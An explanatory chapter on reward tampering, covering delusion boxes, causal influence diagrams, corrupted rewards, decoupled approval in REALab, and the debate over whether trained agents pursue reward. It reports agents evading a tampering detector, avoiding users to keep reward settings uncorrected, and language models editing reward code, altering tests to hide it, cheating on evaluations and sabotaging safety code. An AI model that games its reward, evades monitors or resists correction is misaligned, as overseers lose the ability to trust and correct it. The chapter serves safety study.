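Accidents and attackers caused most of the faults considered so far. An agent can also interfere with its own machinery, and it has a reason to if doing so raises its reward. Checking its calculations would not help, because the agent may be reasoning correctly.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model this opportunity as a box between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action to take in the world and a program d for the box to run. If the world sends the observation o, the agent sees d(o). At first the box passes observations through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box after learning that it exists.

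The reward-seeking agent would program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step once it is confident enough that the box works. The calculation is the same as in the Simpleton Gambit.

The goal-seeking agent would also use the box if faking success is quicker than achieving it. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If faking the right observations takes 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, the agent fakes them once it assigns the box a probability above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent would make the box show a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

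The reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it can still see threats to its code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see those threats. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. It would avoid the delusion box but have no particular reason to do what its designers want.

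### Tracing the paths to reward

Designers would rather remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward than stop using rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to look for such reasons. In them, a square is a decision, a diamond is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and a circle is anything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

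An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would in turn increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. Let A be an action, S the state of the world, R the reward, and Θ the settings of the program that computes the reward. Two chains matter:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\qquad A_1\to \Theta_2\to R_2$$

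The agent is meant to earn reward along the chain through S, by changing the world. Reward function tampering uses the chain through Θ, in which the agent changes the program, its output or the feedback that trains it.

In input tampering, the agent leaves the program that computes its reward alone but changes how the program's information relates to the world. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. An agent can also earn unintended reward without tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The scoring program worked as written, but it didn't reward what its designers wanted.

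If a diagram has no chain of arrows through an event, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause that event. A chain does not prove that the agent has such a goal, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. The diagrams can therefore rule out a particular reason to tamper in a given design, but they cannot show that an agent will tamper.

### Rocks and diamonds

The main example in Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' paper is a grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the agent's reward is

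$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the area})$$

Each setting is either +1 or −1. They start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. A user corrects both settings if the agent passes by. The agent can avoid the user and can also reverse either setting itself by stepping on a tile.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area. The table gives the best behaviour for each type of agent and the resulting rewards per step.

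| Agent | What it does | Reward by its final settings | Reward by the intended settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Sets both to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges plans by its current settings and protects them | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges plans by its current settings and ignores future changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
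| Tries to learn what the user wants | Visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agents that do what the designers want receive the least reward, so a developer who chose a design by reward alone would pick the wrong one.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

The agents in the second and third rows follow a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time k, they judge every future state by the settings in force at k:

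$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

Changing a setting to +1 no longer makes a plan look better, because the agent does not use the new setting to evaluate its present plan. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had earlier set the same requirement for agents that modify themselves.

However, an agent's later actions will follow its later settings. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, who changes its settings, and then spend another hour pushing the rocks back out. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its settings as they are, so it avoids the user. An agent that plans as though its settings will never change has no such reason. Some versions of Sarsa may naturally behave like the first agent and Q-learning like the second, just as they differ in how they respond to off switches.

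Which agent is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidents or about not being able to correct the agent. A protective agent would try to keep radiation from flipping a bit in its reward function. But if a flip had already changed the function, the agent would defend the corrupted version against engineers trying to repair it. An indifferent agent would accept the repair but do nothing to prevent the damage.

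Both designs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The protective agent could also change a setting as an experiment, if the user's reaction would reveal something useful about the world.

### Learning what the user wants

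Another remedy is to have the agent treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent cannot change what the user originally wanted, so it gains nothing by corrupting the evidence. It does gain by getting more evidence, and it may do this in good or bad ways. As a bad case, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

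The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn how feedback relates to that reward. Its designers have to specify the relationship in advance. They commonly assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption does not describe feedback that someone has corrupted. If the specification is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

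In a variant that avoids that specification, the agent works out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting, and then maximises that function. Its actual behaviour cannot change that function, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case. Both methods can also require a lot of computation.

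### Pictures of diamonds

In the input-tampering version of the grid, the agent observes only four tiles, and its reward function uses only that observation. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain place, which is like taping a picture to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Judging plans by the current reward function does not prevent this, because that function also counts fake diamonds.

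Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should instead depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has just taped pictures to its lens knows that the goal area is still empty, so it gains nothing from the pictures.

This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order, so that the same beliefs are stored as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour even though the world hasn't changed. So the agent may also have a reason to protect its way of representing the world, unless it ignores future changes to that representation too.

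The agent's beliefs also have to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler and more serious problems. He gives the example that he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. But a hardware fault could corrupt one belief and leave the rest of the model sound. If a flipped bit made the agent believe that the goal area was full of diamonds, the reward function would reward it as if the diamonds were there.

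Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also consider letting the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In principle, this always works if some fixed policy does the task reliably, because the reward function can withhold reward whenever the agent departs from that policy. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

### When corrupted reward looks like true reward

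All these remedies need some connection between the reward the agent observes and the one its designers intended. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied how much of a connection is enough. In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

One example is a household robot that gets the maximum observed reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor. Can the robot work out that this reward is false?

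Without further assumptions, an agent whose reward signal may be corrupted cannot learn its true reward. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the agent's observations are the same. If baking cakes truly earns a robot 0.8 per step in one world, it earns 0.2 in the other, and the robot has no evidence about which world it is in. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that no policy can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst policy.

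Even a strict limit on corruption may not help. In one class of worlds, at most two states are corrupt and the agent can move freely between states, but an agent that tries to infer the true reward can still settle permanently in a corrupt state. In the worst case, it loses 1 − 1/n per step compared with the best policy, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

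The robot can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. If it could also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example from a person's description, it could compare the reports. Suppose at most q states corrupt what an agent learns there. The agent can then discover the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states.

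When q is 1, three viewpoints are enough, as in von Neumann's system of three machines and a vote. This guarantee, like his, can fail if a single cause corrupts two of the three viewpoints, because those two can outvote the third. An agent seeking more reward might look for such a cause.

An agent that cannot compare viewpoints can still limit the damage by choosing at random among states that seem good enough, a method called quantilisation. Suppose 100 states appear to give high reward and 5 of them are corrupt. An agent that always picks the highest observed reward might spend all its time in a corrupt state, while one that picks at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of choosing a corrupt state. Quantilisation helps only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

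### Learning from approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues applied the idea of separating feedback from the state it describes. Their agents learn from approval, a score for how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, so an agent needs to consider only its next action.

Rewarding an agent with approval does not by itself remove its reason to tamper. Suppose tidying a room earns an approval of 1 and pressing a hidden button earns 0, but the button adds 10 to the agent's next score. An ordinary learner presses the button because the added 10 outweighs the 1 for tidying.

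In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks for a score on the other, and it learns only from that score. If it presses the button a fraction p of the time, the average scores are

$$\text{tidying: }1+10p\qquad\qquad\text{pressing: }0+10p$$

Tidying always scores 1 higher, so the agent learns to tidy. Pressing the button still inflates the scores, but by the same amount for both actions.

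Uesato and colleagues proved that this method works if tampering adds the same amount to every score in a given state. It would fail if a hidden button raised only the score for pressing buttons. If the button instead replaced every score with the same number, the agent would have nothing to learn from. The method also needs a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term effects, which is much harder than recording whether a task succeeded.

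They tested the method in REALab, a three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues built so that agents could reach their own feedback. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents each reward, and the agent can pick up or push the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reward, while moving the other corrupts all later rewards. In the task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

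An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The task score was the average true reward.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
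| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on ordinary reward went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents trained on plain approval collected apples until their route passed near a block, then used it to raise their score. The 6% in the last row measures accidents, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

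The detector was a neural network that penalised the agent for tampering and ended the episode when its confidence that the agent was tampering exceeded 50%. It caught all tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering a stop in 46% of episodes. A check that works on accidents, or on agents trained without it, may therefore fail on an agent that has learned to evade it.

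These results come from two training runs per method. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas human supervisors would make mistakes, and an agent might learn to influence them.

### Would an advanced agent pursue its reward?

The theory so far concerns agents that pursue reward by definition. Researchers disagree about whether training would produce such an agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably interfere with its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

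The agent's experience fits two explanations. The reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, which rules out the first explanation.

Suppose the agent can honestly keep the number at 0.8, the test reduces its total reward by 0.01, and 1,000 steps remain. If the camera's reading determines the reward, using the card adds 0.2 per step, or 200 in total. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives that explanation a probability of more than about 1 in 20,000.

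The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail:

- The agent plans far ahead in a world it has to learn about, and chooses actions for the reward it expects. An agent that considers only its next reward may have little use for an elaborate scheme.
- It can think of possible explanations for its reward at least as well as a person can. A weaker agent might never consider the camera.
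- It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended. In the example, a bias of more than 20,000 to 1 would prevent the test.
- It understands the value of information, and testing is cheap. A camera that shut down permanently when covered would make the test expensive.
- Its actions are varied enough to make interference possible. A chess program that can only output moves may have no way to reach its score.
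- It can overcome people who try to stop it, if that is possible at all. This matters for how much harm the agent does, rather than for whether it wants to interfere.

Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent that controls its reward would still have reason to protect that control, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent becomes a survival agent.

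Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the first assumption. Turner thinks that training on reward will not generally produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimiser would give up the pizza for the reward.

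His reasoning is easiest to see in the basic policy-gradient rule, which updates the network's weights θ after action a in state s:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The reward r sets how strongly the update reinforces the action just taken, and α is the size of the learning step. The rule doesn't require the trained network to represent reward or have it as a goal. The rule also reinforces only actions the agent takes. If an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering in each episode, the chance that the rule reinforces tampering even once in a million training episodes is about 0.1%, however large the reward for tampering would have been.

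The REALab results are consistent with this. The blocks were within easy reach, so the agents tampered by chance during training and the updates reinforced the tampering. Those experiments do not show that an agent that had never tampered would start. An agent like AIXI would, because it predicts the reward of actions it has never taken.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for many other learning algorithms. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different systems. The distinction is less clear for language models, because developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, but a model can also read about how people will score its work and reason about it.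 Training could reinforce a general habit of finding out what the scorer checks, which would then extend to kinds of tampering the model had never tried.

### What language models have done

Experiments on language models support that possibility. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task it had never practised, in which it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also altered the tests in a way that hid the change. A version without the earlier training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

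METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in ordinary tests. It did so in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, sometimes by changing how the test measured its performance instead of improving the program as asked. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR suggested that the difference might arise because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

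These were tests rather than training, so a high score could no longer change o3's weights. The model still pursued high scores in some tasks, which is hard to explain if training had taught it only to do the work. But Turner's definition requires a reward optimiser to choose reward over the task reliably, and o3 usually did not.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat in training could lead a model to other misconduct. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that they knew allowed cheating, and it learned to cheat. When they later asked it to help with code for safety research, including a detector for this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the wider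 misconduct, but not the cheating itself.

By 2026, developers were treating the problem as routine engineering, as in the hardened scoring program for Intern-S2-Preview. Such cheating is reward tampering in the strict sense only when the model changes the process that scores it, for example by rewriting a test. A model that copies a leaked answer is exploiting a weak test.

All of these models worked through software, and a model that can edit a scoring file has no need to tamper with the memory that holds it. None of the three studies reports a model that disturbed memory, voltage or a processor to raise its score. None was designed to test whether a model would, so their results provide little evidence about how likely it is.

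Interfering with hardware can become an instrumental goal for an agent only if its actions can affect its reward through that hardware. This could be the case if the scoring program runs on the same vulnerable graphics card as the agent's sandbox. A capable agent might then have reason to tamper with the card if its developers had blocked every easier route in software. Running the scoring program on a separate machine would remove the direct route. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs that give the agent nothing to gain from tampering.
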